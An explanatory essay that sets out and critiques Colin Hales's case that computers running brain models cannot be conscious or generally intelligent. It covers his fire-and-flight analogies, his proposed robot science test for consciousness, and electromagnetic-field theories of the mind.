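# Colin Hales's argument against computationalist AGI and for brain-like hardware

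## Who Colin Hales is, and his distinction between a model and the real thing

Colin Hales is an Australian engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne. He argues that a computer running a model of a brain will have neither consciousness nor general intelligence, however accurate the model is. He thinks a machine with both would need hardware that physically reproduces the brain's electromagnetic activity.

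Hales came to the study of the brain from electronics. His University of Melbourne staff profile, *Dr Colin Hales*, lists an honours degree from Monash University, a master's from Brunel University and a doctorate from Melbourne, where he is now an honorary fellow in the Department of Anatomy and Physiology. The doctorate was in electrical engineering. He told the philosopher Tam Hunt in a podcast interview, *Can computers ever be conscious?*, that he used it to compute the fields that nerve cells produce when charged atoms cross their membranes. He has spent much of his working life making models, so he does not object to them as such. He also told Hunt that his interest began with machine intelligence and led from there to consciousness. At the time of the interview he had just turned 69 and had worked on the problem for 22 years, mostly in what he called a "bubble of silence".

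Hales attributes some of that silence to the subject. In *Learning experience* (Hales, 2012), a short piece on the science of consciousness, he recalled that until about twenty years earlier, researchers who studied private experience avoided the word "consciousness" because they could lose their funding or career for using it.

Hales opposes computationalism, the thesis that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever hardware runs it. He thinks computers will lack both P-consciousness and artificial general intelligence (AGI). P-consciousness, short for phenomenal consciousness, is the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache or to see red. Hales also calls it the first-person perspective, and *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (Hales and Ericson, 2022) uses the two terms interchangeably. Most people take AGI to mean a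 machine with intelligence as broad as a human's, but Hales specifically requires a machine that can model what nobody yet knows.

Both claims rest on a distinction between a model and a replication. A model is an abstract description of a natural process that a computer or chip can run. A replication is an artefact in which the process itself takes place. For example, a flight simulator models flight, while an aeroplane replicates it.

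### The talk and the essay of 2012

Hales made the case in public twice in 2012, under the same title. One of the talks was at the Singularity Summit Australia, a conference about machines overtaking human intelligence, held at RMIT University in Melbourne on 18 and 19 August. The organiser's announcement, *Singularity Summit* (Ford, 2012), billed him as a "Bio Inspired AI Engineer/Researcher". *Singularity Summit Australia 2012* lists his talk as "The Modern Phlogiston – Why Thinking Machines don't Need Computers". He also joined a panel called "Intelligence and Substrates" with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who spoke on "Universal AI", and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who spoke on "Substrate-Independent Minds". The list has no abstract for Hales's talk, but Ford made videos covering all parts of the summit, and most are on his YouTube channel.

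Melbourne had also hosted summits in the two previous years. The list of advertised speakers for 2011 in ISPR's *Call* (2011) does not include Hales, though it ends with "and many more". Nguyen (2010), *2010 Australian Singularity Summit Talk*, a blog post by one of the 2010 speakers, does not mention him either. Only his appearance at the 2012 meeting is certain.

The written version came first, in Hales's (2012) essay *The modern phlogiston*, which the website The Conversation published on 25 June. It tells three short stories. In 100,000 BCE, someone cooks a dead animal over a fire without knowing what fire is. In the early twentieth century, the Wright brothers test shapes in a makeshift wind tunnel, find that some produce less drag and more lift, and eventually fly a few feet. A hundred years later, a trainee pilot in a simulator stalls a jetliner over a shopping mall for fun. Nobody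 is hurt, and the trainee climbs out after 16,384 simulated kilometres without having gone anywhere.

If a computed model of fire were the same thing as fire, Hales writes, the computer should burst into flames, and a computer running the physics of flight should fly. Nobody expects this. But people who try to build AGI with computers do expect a computed model of a brain to do what the brain does. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

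1. Running a computed model of a natural process does not, in the cases everyone agrees on, make the process happen.
2. Thinking is a natural process, which brains carry out by means of their own physics.
3. A computer running a model of a brain has the physics of a computer in place of the physics of a brain.
4. So nobody should presume that the computer thinks.

The fourth step claims less than Hales's reputation and some of his own rhetoric suggest. In The Conversation, he writes that the expectation is "without precedent in science", and he ends by looking forward to finding out by experiment which parts of cognition a model can compute and which it can't. His complaint is about where the burden of proof lies, and it leaves open that a computer might think. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes more bluntly that AGI developers who use computers "profoundly confuse the map with the territory".

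The philosopher John Searle made the fire comparison in 1980, pointing out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn anything down. He likewise argued that a program that simulates understanding does not thereby understand. Hales, an engineer, wants to stop arguing and build the alternative, an inorganic brain tissue that would work by the same physics as living tissue.

This is why the title refers to phlogiston, a substance that chemists for much of the eighteenth century believed burning things gave off, until Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning is a combination with oxygen. Hales compares computationalism to phlogiston because he sees it as a received view that its holders never think to question. That may be a fair description of how some people hold the view, but it is premature as an argument, since Lavoisier had experimental results and Hales, in 2012, had only a proposal for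 an experiment. He more or less admits this in his last line, where he says that he would rather build the tissue and settle the matter as Lavoisier did.

Hales uses the stories about cooking and the Wrights to answer the objection that nobody can build an artificial brain without first having a theory of how brains think. People cooked for a very long time before anyone had a theory of combustion, and the detailed physics of flight came after the first flights. Hales concludes that he can build an artificial brain first and find out afterwards whether and how it works.

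This is good history and a reasonable way to do engineering, but computationalists can also claim to follow the Wright brothers. The Wrights were inspired by birds, but they kept the lift and left out the feathers and the flapping. They could find out what produced lift by measuring it directly in a wind tunnel. Anyone trying to replicate thinking also has to choose what to keep. Hales bets that electromagnetic fields are essential to thinking, as lift is to flight. A computationalist would say that the pattern of information processing is essential and that the fields, like feathers, can be left out.

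Hales's second argument in the essay is that computers have failed to produce AGI ever since the 1950s. He compares this to engineers spending sixty years building one brilliant flight simulator after another, stepping out of each one still in Melbourne, and never suspecting that the physics of flight is missing. His examples are Deep Blue, which IBM built to play chess, and Watson, which it built to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Both solve specific problems, and he counts neither as a step towards general intelligence. Later successes could weaken an argument based on past failures. Even in 2012, the failures could also be explained by computers that were too small and programs that were too crude. They count against computation itself only if the attempts were otherwise good enough to have succeeded.

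### Flight or arithmetic

The standard reply to the fire comparison is that Hales chose only examples where computing something fails to produce the real thing. A computed fire does not burn, but if a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the result is 42, a real sum and not just a model of one. Similarly, Deep Blue really beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, although a person had to move the pieces for it.

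The difference comes from what counts as an instance of each process. Flying means moving through the air, so a device that stays on the ground isn't flying, whatever its screens show. Adding means getting from two numbers to their total by any physical means, such as fingers, beads, gears or transistors. An accurate enough model of a process like addition is therefore also a replication of it.

Even the flight simulator belongs partly on this side. The trainee in Hales's story was really practising touch-and-go landings, and airlines pay for simulators because the skill carries over to the aircraft. The simulator cannot transport anyone, but it can provide everything in flying that depends on getting the information right.

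Computationalism is the view that thinking, including felt experience, is entirely like arithmetic rather than like flight. The fire comparison can't refute that view, since computationalists agree that a model of fire is not fire. It does show, more narrowly, that running an accurate model of a brain on a machine is not by itself a reason to believe that the machine thinks. That conclusion needs a further premise about what kind of process thinking is, and Hales is right that people in the field often take that premise for granted.

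But he needs a premise of his own, that thinking is like fire and flight in that a model of it is not the real thing, and the essay does not argue for it. He points out that brain tissue works by electromagnetic field coupling as well as by the pulses that travel along nerve fibres. This is evidence about how brains work, but it doesn't establish that thinking requires the same physics. A mechanical adding machine also works through particular physics, that of brass parts and friction, yet addition can be done without them.

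The answer may also differ for different parts of the mind. Planning a route or checking a proof looks like arithmetic, because the job is done if the right answer comes out. To many people, pain looks more like heat, because a correct description of a pain does not seem to produce it. Someone could therefore hold that computers will one day outthink everybody without feeling anything. Hales intends the phrase "thinking machines" in the essay's title to cover both intelligence and feeling. When the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch suggested that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, he told Hunt that he expected the idea to prove "rubbish". He thinks a machine without a first-person perspective would show a permanent deficit in its behaviour.

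### What a model leaves out

Ten years after the essay, Hales addressed the arithmetic reply more directly in his paper with Marissa Ericson of the University of Southern California. They grant that the brain is a peculiar case. If a researcher writes down some part of the brain's signalling as an abstract model, the information transformations in the model are identical to the ones apparently going on in the tissue. This isn't true of a kidney, which produces purified blood, or a fire, which produces heat. With the brain, the match would indicate that the model does everything the brain does. They think this resemblance is unique to neuroscience and explains why computing has been so influential there.

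This concession is nearly the computationalist's whole point, so Hales can no longer rely on the example of fire alone.

He answers by going back to the moment when the researcher lifts the process out of the tissue (the paper's phrase is "mentally excised"). To write the model, somebody has to decide what in the tissue counts as the signal. Checking the model's predictions may never reveal what they left out, because all the predictions can be right even if the model omits something else the tissue was doing. Hales and Ericson ask what the brain's equivalent of the purified blood or the heat is, and suggest that it is the first-person perspective, along with whatever work it does in the brain. They say the only way to find out is to keep the physics in one version, abstract it away in another, and compare the two.

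Koene, who sat on the panel with Hales in 2012, had described the same step as ordinary scientific practice. *Singularity Summit Australia 2012* includes his abstract for a seminar at Monash three days before the summit, in which he says that all modern science represents things, and that in doing so "we pick the signals that interest us". He thinks whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain's function into other hardware, depends on working out precisely which signals those are and then splitting the job into many smaller ones. He and Hales agree about what a modeller does but disagree about how likely the modeller is to leave out something that matters.

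Hales's answer seems right as a warning. Nobody has a list of everything in brain tissue that contributes to thought, and a model built from an incomplete list could fail in ways its builders would not anticipate. But the answer has a gap as an argument that computers cannot think. Hales and Ericson first say that *if* the brain's fields deliver part of the first-person perspective, then a model without the fields has lost it. A few sentences later, they drop the condition and state as fact that the fields are what delivers it. Only their electromagnetic account of consciousness could justify that step.

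They also accuse computationalists of relying on strong emergence, in which a property appears that the account of the parts gives no reason to expect. In this case, experience somehow appears when the program runs. This is a fair description, but it doesn't favour Hales, because they concede in the same paper that electromagnetic theories cannot yet explain experience either.

A harder problem is explaining what the lost ingredient is supposed to do. If it affects which nerve cells fire, and when, then the first model was incomplete and the modeller can add the missing part. Fields can be computed, and the paper itself proposes to calculate them from Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electricity and magnetism, when designing the kind of chip Hales wants to build. Hales can correctly answer that a computed field is still not a field, but this repeats the fire comparison, and the computationalist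 will ask again why thinking needs the field itself when the computer has already worked out its effects.

If the ingredient makes no difference to the firing, a computer with the right model would behave just as the brain does and lack only the experience. Hales could then keep his claim about consciousness but not his claim about intelligence.

Hales predicts a permanent behavioural deficit, which commits him to the first alternative, so he needs a reason why adding to the model would never be enough. His definition of AGI already contains the most promising one. A general intelligence has to cope with what nobody knows yet, but a modeller can only put in what somebody already knows. Coping with the unknown is a scientist's job, and Hales had been using scientists as his test case since 2009.

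## Doing science as a test of consciousness and of computationalism

Hales uses the human scientist as a benchmark for machines in two papers. In *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Hales, 2009), he proposed a test that a machine would pass by making a small discovery and putting it to use. In *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (Hales, 2011), he asked whether a scientist made of software could match a human one, and concluded that computationalism is false. Both papers rest on the premise that scientific observation takes place in the scientist's P-consciousness, and that nobody could therefore do original science without it.

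When an astronomer reads a dial, the instrument makes one measurement out in the world, and the astronomer's retina makes another at the edge of the body. For Hales, scientific observation happens only when the brain turns the retina's signals into an experienced scene with a dial in it, so neither measurement counts as one. In *Kaboom*, a 2005 post to an email forum called the Everything list, he was already arguing that all human knowledge is grounded in experience.

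His evidence is that science suffers when experience is impaired or absent. People who hallucinate form false beliefs about the world, and people in dreamless sleep observe nothing. He put this more bluntly on the Everything list after Finney (2007) asked, in *How would a computer know if it were conscious?*, how a machine could settle that question about itself. Hales proposed a contest in which a computer and a human both do science on something new to them. He suggested that anyone who doubted that science needs consciousness try doing science with their eyes closed: "Qualia gone = Science GONE" ("qualia" is another name for P-consciousness).

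Closing your eyes also stops light from reaching the retina, though, and a lens cap would stop a robot too. A fair experiment would remove the experience and leave the signals. Blindsight, which Hales mentions in passing in 2009, comes closer, because people with this condition can respond to objects without any visual experience of them. Nobody does science by blindsight, which fits his premise. But the brain damage that causes blindsight also destroys a lot of visual processing, so the condition doesn't show which loss is responsible.

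The mathematician Russell Standish replied in Finney's thread that biological evolution is creative, but few people think the biosphere is conscious. Hales answered that evolution had nothing to do with his choice of benchmark. He could have added that his 2009 paper defines scientific behaviour narrowly, as producing explicit beliefs that other people can take away and check, which evolution doesn't do. But the test in the same paper requires only behaviour that uses a rule, not an explicit statement, so Standish's example is still a partial objection.

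### The ambiguity of the senses

Hales bases his main argument for the premise on physics. A photon that strikes the retina changes a retinal protein in the same way whether it came from across the room or across the galaxy. More generally, infinitely many arrangements of the outside world would produce exactly the same sensory signals. Engineers call working back from an effect to its cause an inverse problem, and Hales considers such problems intractable unless something besides the signals helps. He traces the ambiguity to electromagnetism, because the field at one place isn't enough to determine which distant charges produced it.

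He then imagines two agents with identical sense organs facing the same unfamiliar object. One has only the signals from those organs. It can look for patterns in them, but it can't separate what belongs to the object from what belongs to its own sensors. The other agent also has P-consciousness, which presents the object as a thing out in the world. Because human scientists do find laws that hold for any observer, Hales infers that they must have something besides the signals, and that this is P-consciousness. He calls it a "natural proxy-supervisor", meaning that it does the job of a human teacher who tells a learning program what its data are about. He argues that it must do this job but doesn't explain how.

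The trouble is that the brain has to build the experience out of the same ambiguous signals. Hales accepts this when he describes the brain constructing a visual scene from activity in the retina. Information theory gives a precise form to the difficulty. Let W be the state of the outside world, S the signals at the senses, and E the resulting experience. If the world affects the experience only through the signals, then

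I(W; E) ≤ I(W; S)

where I(X; Y) is the amount that knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Experience might put the information into a more useful form, but it can't restore what was never in the signals.

Hales could avoid this problem if the brain had some contact with the world that bypassed the senses. He writes at one point that consciousness gives access to the distant world "by means unspecified". But he also points out that P-consciousness can be fooled, and that this is why virtual reality is possible. A headset fakes only the sensory signals, and the experience changes to match them, as one would expect if those signals were the brain's only contact with the world.

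The brain can add assumptions about what the world is like to the signals it receives. Evolution and earlier learning can supply these assumptions, which make many inverse problems manageable. Hales's own example is EEG, the recording of electrical activity at the scalp. Many patterns of activity inside the head could produce the same recording, so researchers narrow them down with assumptions about anatomy and plausible sources. People also resolve ambiguities by moving around, touching things and building instruments. A robot can do all of this too, and none of it obviously requires the robot to feel anything.

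### No free lunch

Hales also finds support in David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem about learning from examples. Roughly, if every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on inputs they have not seen.

For example, suppose there are three switches, each of which may or may not light a lamp. A learner tries two, and both light it. If all eight possible wirings are equally likely, two fit what the learner has seen, and the third switch works in only one of those. Any method of predicting the third switch is therefore right half the time, including the sensible one of expecting it to work like the others.

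Hales concludes that a program can do no better than chance at working out the causes of its signals unless a human supplies the connection. But the theorem depends on giving equal weight to every possible world, and in most of those worlds the past doesn't help predict the future. An electrician who wires two switches to a lamp has probably wired the third in the same way. In a world with regularities like that, a learner will do better if its assumptions match them.

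The theorem also applies to brains, so if it ruled out learning from signals by programs, it would rule it out for people too. Hales answers that consciousness makes the difference, and that when a program appears to learn about the world, human engineers have already helped by deciding how to handle its inputs. Engineers often do help in this way, but evolution gave the brain a similar head start, and nobody concludes from this that brains can't make discoveries. The theorem shows that a learner needs suitable assumptions, but not that they have to take the form of conscious experience.

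### The reward room and the science room

The P-Conscious Scientist Test (PCST) is more practical than the argument behind it. Hales describes it as a specialised version of Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to match everything people can do in the real world. The PCST requires only a simple piece of science. The candidate is a robot whose designers know how large and heavy it may be and what physical abilities it needs, but nothing about where the testers will put it. The robot also needs a motive, so Hales suggests something like hunger, tied to the charge in its power supply, which puts it in what he calls a "do science or die" situation.

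His worked example has three stages:

1. The robot enters the reward room, where a polygon hides an energy supply. To reach the energy, the robot has to assemble objects in a certain pattern against a black dot on the polygon. It doesn't know this, and the task is complex enough that it is very unlikely to succeed by accident in the time allowed. It uses up energy, gets to know the room and fails, which confirms that it did not already know the rule.
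2. A way opens into the science room. Here objects repeatedly assemble themselves into a pattern that Hales calls the "Knight's Waltz", after the knight's move in chess: one step, a right turn, then two steps. Each time they do, the robot gets a little energy, less than it spends by being there, and the objects scatter again. The pattern is this room's law of nature. Eventually the rewards stop and the way back opens.
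3. The robot returns to the reward room and has to make the Knight's Waltz itself, from completely different objects. It gets nothing for merely repeating whatever it was doing when the earlier rewards arrived. It passes if it releases the energy within a time limit that the testers have set by trying the task on humans.

Changing the objects matters because a robot that had only memorised what the science room looked like would then fail. The robot needs no language, since it shows what it has learned by applying that knowledge. The test therefore avoids one familiar problem with tests for consciousness, which is that a machine may have learned the right things to say about inner life from people.

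Humans are the positive control, the group that should pass. Hales would enclose them in hardware that limits them to the robot's abilities. If computationalism is false, a robot that runs on computation could serve as the placebo. He would repeat the trials with new rooms and new laws, and sometimes with misleading ones.

Hales also suggests a harder version with mirrors. The robot is shown two scenes that look identical to it, one of which contains a mirror, and has to work out that the mirror is there. He thinks this requires "an internal phenomenal representation" of the room. It does seem to require a representation, but whether that representation must also be phenomenal, or felt, is what is in dispute. The robot could also find out about the mirror by driving behind it.

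Under Hales's rule, a robot that passes has at least the visual P-consciousness needed for the task. Failing does not show that a robot has no P-consciousness, since a blind person would also fail. A chimpanzee that passed would count as conscious but not as a scientist. Hales adds that once a machine passed, scientists would have to consider giving it the ethical treatment they give laboratory animals.

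No one appears to have published a report of the test being run. Hales (2009) announced the paper on the Everything list in a post titled *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness*, where he said the test was possible but would be neither easy nor cheap.

### What a pass would prove

A robot could pass without being conscious if Hales is wrong that the task cannot be done unconsciously. The Knight's Waltz is a simple spatial pattern. A camera, software that tracks objects and a program that looks for repeated arrangements could plausibly find and reproduce it together. Hales says that tests of this kind are "nothing more than very basic intelligence tests", so he needs the premise to treat one as a test for consciousness.

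In a drug trial, if patients on the placebo recover as often as patients on the drug, researchers conclude that the drug did not cause the recovery. By the same reasoning, if the computational robot passed the PCST, they would conclude that passing doesn't depend on consciousness. Under Hales's rule, they should instead conclude that the robot is conscious. The result alone would show that at least one of these conclusions is true, but not which one, and people will choose the one they found more plausible beforehand.

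Hales expects the reply "I can imagine the machine doing all that with no consciousness at all." He answers that scientists don't allow this kind of objection anywhere else. Nobody has seen a neutrino, but physicists accept that neutrinos exist because certain measurements depend on them. A critic can't overturn this by imagining the same measurements without neutrinos. He thinks the same standard should apply to consciousness. Scientists demand experience as evidence for everything they accept, so he finds it odd for them to deny that their work is evidence of experience. He compares this to relying on a clock for the time and then denying that there is a clock.

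This is a good answer to someone whose objection rests only on imagination. It also gives a decent reason to believe that human scientists are conscious, though few people doubt that. It works less well against someone who can open up the robot and show how each step led to the next without mentioning experience, because that person has a rival explanation, and physicists would take a rival explanation of the neutrino measurements seriously. Hales could reply that a complete description of a brain's atoms wouldn't mention experience either, a point he makes in the paper. That is true, so tracing the mechanism can't prove that the robot is unconscious, but passing the test still doesn't prove that it is conscious.

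He also rejects the argument from philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to humans but have no experience. Neuroscientists have found that brain activity and experience go together closely enough to support a whole field of research. He therefore calls it "nonsensical" to remove the experience while keeping every atom doing the same "dance". Even if he is right, this doesn't show that the robot has experience, because the robot is not physically identical to a human. Someone can think zombies are impossible and still doubt that a machine made of motors and silicon feels anything, as Hales himself does about computers. He was less strict about zombies later in 2009, when he recommended Selmer Bringsjord's paper "The Zombie Attack on the Computational Conception of Mind" to the Everything list and called its argument the same as his own.

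Near the end of the paper, Hales allows that a robot might be capable of scientific observation even though there is nothing it is like to be the robot while it observes. He thinks there is something it is like, but he accepts that nobody will settle the matter until after a robot has passed the test and researchers have isolated the physics responsible. This is a large concession for a test of P-consciousness, since that term means what it is like. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* describes the longstanding worry that outward behaviour alone could never prove that a machine is conscious. The PCST makes faking harder, but it doesn't remove that worry.

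### A scientist made of software

Hales turns from consciousness to computationalism, which he abbreviates as COMP, in his 2011 paper *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature*. In the abstract, he describes three scenarios, A, B and C, and gives the conclusion of each but few of the steps leading to it.

In Scenario A, Hales claims that you can simulate a scientist if you already know everything, but then there is no point in doing it. He made a similar argument at the end of the 2009 paper, in reply to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann is supposed to have said that if somebody stated precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always build a machine to do it. Hales's example of what a machine cannot do is original science. He argues that nobody can specify it precisely in advance, because anyone who could would already have the discovery, and the machine would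 be "an actor with a script".

This argument confuses a discovery with a method for making discoveries. A programmer has to specify the method, but a learning program that takes in new data can reach results its programmer never knew. Simulating a scientist and the whole world they study might require knowing everything about that world. A software scientist with cameras and a laboratory doesn't need a simulated world, because it can observe the real one.

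Hales objected that a learning program has to fit anything new into its existing models, or into its existing model for making new models, so the novelty itself never shapes the result. But a brain also handles new things with whatever learning mechanisms it already has. The PCST also lets designers build a robot that has "learned how to learn", provided they teach it nothing about the test. Hales therefore accepts that people can build a discoverer without knowing what it will discover, so he needs another reason why it can't be a computer.

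Scenario B is meant to supply one. Hales concludes that a computational scientist could never propose or debate that computationalism is a law of nature. He explained the reasoning on the Everything list in August 2009, when a 30-page refutation of computationalism, apparently this paper, was in peer review. ronaldheld (2009), in *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*, reproduces his exchange with another member, Brent Meeker. The argument is as follows:

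1. Assume that computationalism is true. Then a robot running the right program, based on a human-made law of how scientists work, should be indistinguishable from a human scientist.
2. The program is a formal system, which means that it follows a fixed set of rules, even if some of the rules change others.
3. Human scientists are informal. They contradict themselves and each other, they break rules, and they put forward hypotheses that may be false and correct them later.
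4. A human can propose that computationalism is true and be wrong about it. The robot can't, because it could never know that it was wrong.
5. So the robot and the human differ, and computationalism is false.

Meeker pointed out that a simple program can produce the same statements as a human. Hales replied that the robot would have no way of knowing that a rule had been broken or that evidence was forged, so producing the statements wasn't the issue. Meeker then said that a formal system can be wrong and find this out "just like anybody else by receiving new information". He also asked how anyone could tell an informal system from one that nobody had formalised yet. Hales's evidence was that people with much the same brains hold all kinds of contradictory beliefs, which he said he had "measured" rather than asserted.

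Hales had measured disagreement, and rule-following systems can disagree. Two copies of a learning program will reach different conclusions if they get different data, and one program can store two claims that contradict each other. Bruno Marchal (2009), a logician who agreed with part of Hales's conclusion, told him in the same thread that the argument from informality rested on a confusion of levels. A machine can follow its rules perfectly and still express inconsistent beliefs. Hales had made the same point about brains in the PCST paper, writing that smooth, lawful electrical activity can produce beliefs that jump about illogically, but he gives no reason why this can't also be true of a computer.

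Quentin Anciaux (2009), also in that thread, accused Hales of assuming what he set out to prove. Hales answered that his argument was a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which he supposes that computationalism is true and then looks for a single difference between the robot and the human. He now said the difference was that, in a world where computationalism is false, informal beings could fake all the robot's evidence without the robot ever finding out. Anciaux asked where Hales had shown that humans are informal. If computationalism is true, a human mind is itself a program with data, so Hales can't take the third step without first rejecting the view he is supposed to be assuming.

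Anciaux seems to be right about this. The forgery argument also has another weakness. It depends on a difference between humans and robots, but Hales himself remarked that a brilliant virtual reality could completely fool a human too, which puts them in the same position.

Hales's definition of computationalism caused some of the disagreement. In the messages that Marchal quotes, Hales defined it as the claim that a computed model of any natural thing, if detailed and embodied enough, is equivalent to the thing. Marchal replied that he was not defending this thesis. Hales's definition is much broader than the claim that minds are computations, since it would cover even fire.

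Scenario C is the most useful of the three. In it, the artificial scientist studies itself and humans to find the law of nature that produces scientists like itself. Hales says in his abstract that if a computational scientist passed a test of scientific behaviour, this would support computationalism. He calls such a test "quite practical" and says it would work for a machine of any design. He also argues that the computational scientist could not cope with liars, which he counts as further evidence against computationalism. But liars fool human scientists too, and people catch them by checking their claims against other evidence, which a program can also do.

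B and C are hard to accept together in full. If scenario B proved "with certainty" that computationalism is false, no test result could support computationalism. But B doesn't work as a proof, so C is the better guide to what should change Hales's mind. Under C, he has to count a computational system that succeeds at doing science as evidence against his own view.

If a single machine passed the test, we still wouldn't know which of its parts made the difference. Hales suggested a way to investigate this in 2009. If designers think that some particular physics produces P-consciousness, they could build a machine with a switch that turns that physics off, and see whether the machine stops passing. The switch would have to leave the rest of the machine working, because otherwise the machine might fail for some other reason. Hales's candidate for the physics is the electromagnetic field that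 brain tissue produces.

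## Electromagnetic fields as the basis of consciousness, and a second kind of scientific law

A nerve cell at rest has slightly more negative charge just inside its membrane than just outside. The voltage across the membrane is less than a tenth of a volt, but the membrane is only a few millionths of a millimetre thick, so the electric field within it is very strong. Hales and Pockett (2014), in *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields*, put it at between one million and ten million volts per metre.

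When the cell fires, pores in the membrane called ion channels open and let charged atoms through. This movement changes the electric field around the cell and also produces a magnetic field. The contributions of all the channels add together at each point in the tissue, and the total electric field E and magnetic field B exert a force on every charge q there:

F = q(E + v × B)

where v is the velocity of the charge. In principle, then, one neuron can influence another through the field, without a synapse. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling.

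Hales (2014) published his doctoral work on these fields as *The origins of the brain's endogenous electromagnetic field* ("endogenous" means produced by the brain tissue itself). In an article from the same year, he and Susan Pockett of the University of Auckland argue that the currents through the membrane dominate the field, because many channels sit close together, point the same way and open at the same moment. In the fluid on either side of the membrane, the charges drift in all directions about 10,000 times more slowly and add little but noise.

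Neuroscientists usually record something less direct, an average voltage called the local field potential, using an electrode that is huge compared with the structures around it. Hales and Pockett point out that infinitely many combinations of electric and magnetic fields could produce the same voltage. They compare this to knowing that you are 20 metres up without knowing whether you are on a balcony or in a tree. Circuit models of neurons get the voltages and currents right even though their fields are nothing like those in the tissue.

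This is probably Hales's best concrete example of a model that predicts correctly and still leaves something out, but the comparison with height overstates the problem. A full contour map gives the slope of the ground everywhere, even though a single height reading does not. Similarly, the voltage at every point in a brain would give its electric field almost completely, because the brain's magnetic fields change too slowly to add much. The difficulty is that nobody can record at every point. If circuit models work so well without the right fields, it is also fair to ask whether the fields do anything.

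### Whether the fields affect the neurons

For a long time, most neuroscientists assumed that the brain's electromagnetic field doesn't affect its neurons. Johnjoe McFadden, of the University of Surrey, compares the role they gave the field to that of the whistle on a steam engine (McFadden, 2023, in *Consciousness*). He has argued since the early 2000s that the field is the seat of consciousness, and he cites a growing number of experiments in which fields do affect neurons.

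In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick applied weak electric fields to slices of cortex and found that the fields could strengthen and pace the tissue's slow rhythm. McFadden cites their work for the field strength needed to influence firing, 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, which is about as strong as the brain's own field. A field of that strength is at least 250,000 times weaker than the field inside a membrane. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues reported in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* that fields changed the voltage of rat neurons by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron typically needs a change of 10 or 20 millivolts to fire. Even so, the fields strongly affected the timing of neurons that were already firing, especially when the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

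Later experiments found larger effects. Nautilus' *Are the Brain’s Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness* describes a 2019 study by Dominique Durand's team at Case Western Reserve University, which used slices of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Slow waves of less than one cycle per second set off neurons that had no synaptic connection to each other. The waves travelled at about a tenth of a metre per second and kept going when the researchers blocked the synapses. In 2018, Kyung-Seok Han and colleagues reported that a single Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, produces a field strong enough to open channels in its neighbours, so that they fire within a millisecond of each other.

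So fields influence firing, at least in some tissue and under some conditions, but none of these experiments shows that fields are conscious. Most of them used slices of tissue, which presumably felt nothing. The Purkinje cells are even harder to link to consciousness, because the cerebellum seems to contribute little or nothing to experience. McFadden accepts this, and suggests that the cerebellum is so tightly folded that its fields cancel out at larger scales. If he is right, neurons can influence each other through fields without producing consciousness.

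McFadden puts more weight on work by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller, who studied working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. The neurons that took part in holding a given memory varied from trial to trial, while the electric field stayed more stable. McFadden concludes that the memory is in the field. But the field's stability doesn't show this, because a total is often steadier than its parts. For example, the number of people in a railway station at 9 a.m. may hardly change from one day to the next, although the people do.

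McFadden has also proposed a more direct test: applying a field that cancels an animal's own and seeing whether the animal's behaviour changes. A change would show only that the field affects firing, not whether the animal's experience had been in the field or in the neurons that the field was helping to control.

Ephaptic coupling is also not enough to support Hales's argument against computers, because modellers can add it to their models. Durand's team, for example, simulated the effect of fields on the waves in their slices.

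### Claim C1

In 2022, Hales and Ericson made a more general argument that doesn't depend on ephaptic coupling. They start from the standard model of particle physics, the accepted theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, and consider each force in turn. The strong and weak nuclear forces act inside the nuclei of atoms. Gravity is at least 16 orders of magnitude weaker than electromagnetism, so it has no practical effect on how a brain works. That leaves electromagnetism, which holds atoms and molecules together and accounts for all of chemistry. Electrons and nuclei take up less than one part in 15,000 of the space in an atom, and Hales and Ericson count the rest as field.

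Hales and Ericson apply this to the search for correlates of consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch started the modern search in 1990, when they suggested that neurons firing in rhythm, 40 to 70 times a second, might underlie visual experience. Other researchers have since proposed many other kinds of brain activity. Claim C1 is that all of these are "electromagnetic correlates of consciousness" under other names. Hales and Ericson don't offer C1 as a theory of consciousness, and they expect that at least one existing theory has identified the right activity.

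Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Hales and Ericson reply that, whatever the workspace is, a brain implements it as a single changing electromagnetic field, which the theory omits by describing only information. A workspace theorist can accept this and still hold that sharing the information is what makes it conscious, and that fields are just how brains happen to share it. C1 therefore redescribes the theory without giving its supporters a reason to change their minds.

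Hales and Ericson go further and say that thirty years of research on correlates is evidence that fields produce experience. This doesn't follow. Researchers find correlates by comparing cases, such as a picture that someone notices and the same picture when they miss it. The brain consists of electromagnetic fields in both cases, so that fact can't explain the difference between them. Hales and Ericson themselves say that unconscious processing is also electromagnetic but lacks some further structure that conscious processing has.

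The argument also shifts between two meanings of "field". C1 is true in the broad sense, in which the forces inside a stone are fields too. The experiments on ephaptic coupling concern a much narrower kind, the field that spreads through brain tissue from active membranes. C1 by itself gives no reason to think that consciousness depends on this narrower kind.

Hales and Ericson acknowledge that C1 only shows where to look and doesn't explain consciousness. They write that electromagnetic theories of consciousness fail "in the same way" as all the others, because nothing in the standard model describes what it is like to be a field or explains why it should be like anything. They compare this to Newton's second law, F = mA, which relates force, mass and acceleration but wouldn't explain why a mass had feelings, if it had any. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and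 Don't Think, About Consciousness*, also admit that physics doesn't specify which field patterns produce which experiences, but they set this aside as "a secondary issue". It is the main issue for deciding which machines could be conscious, though it may be secondary for deciding what neuroscientists should study next.

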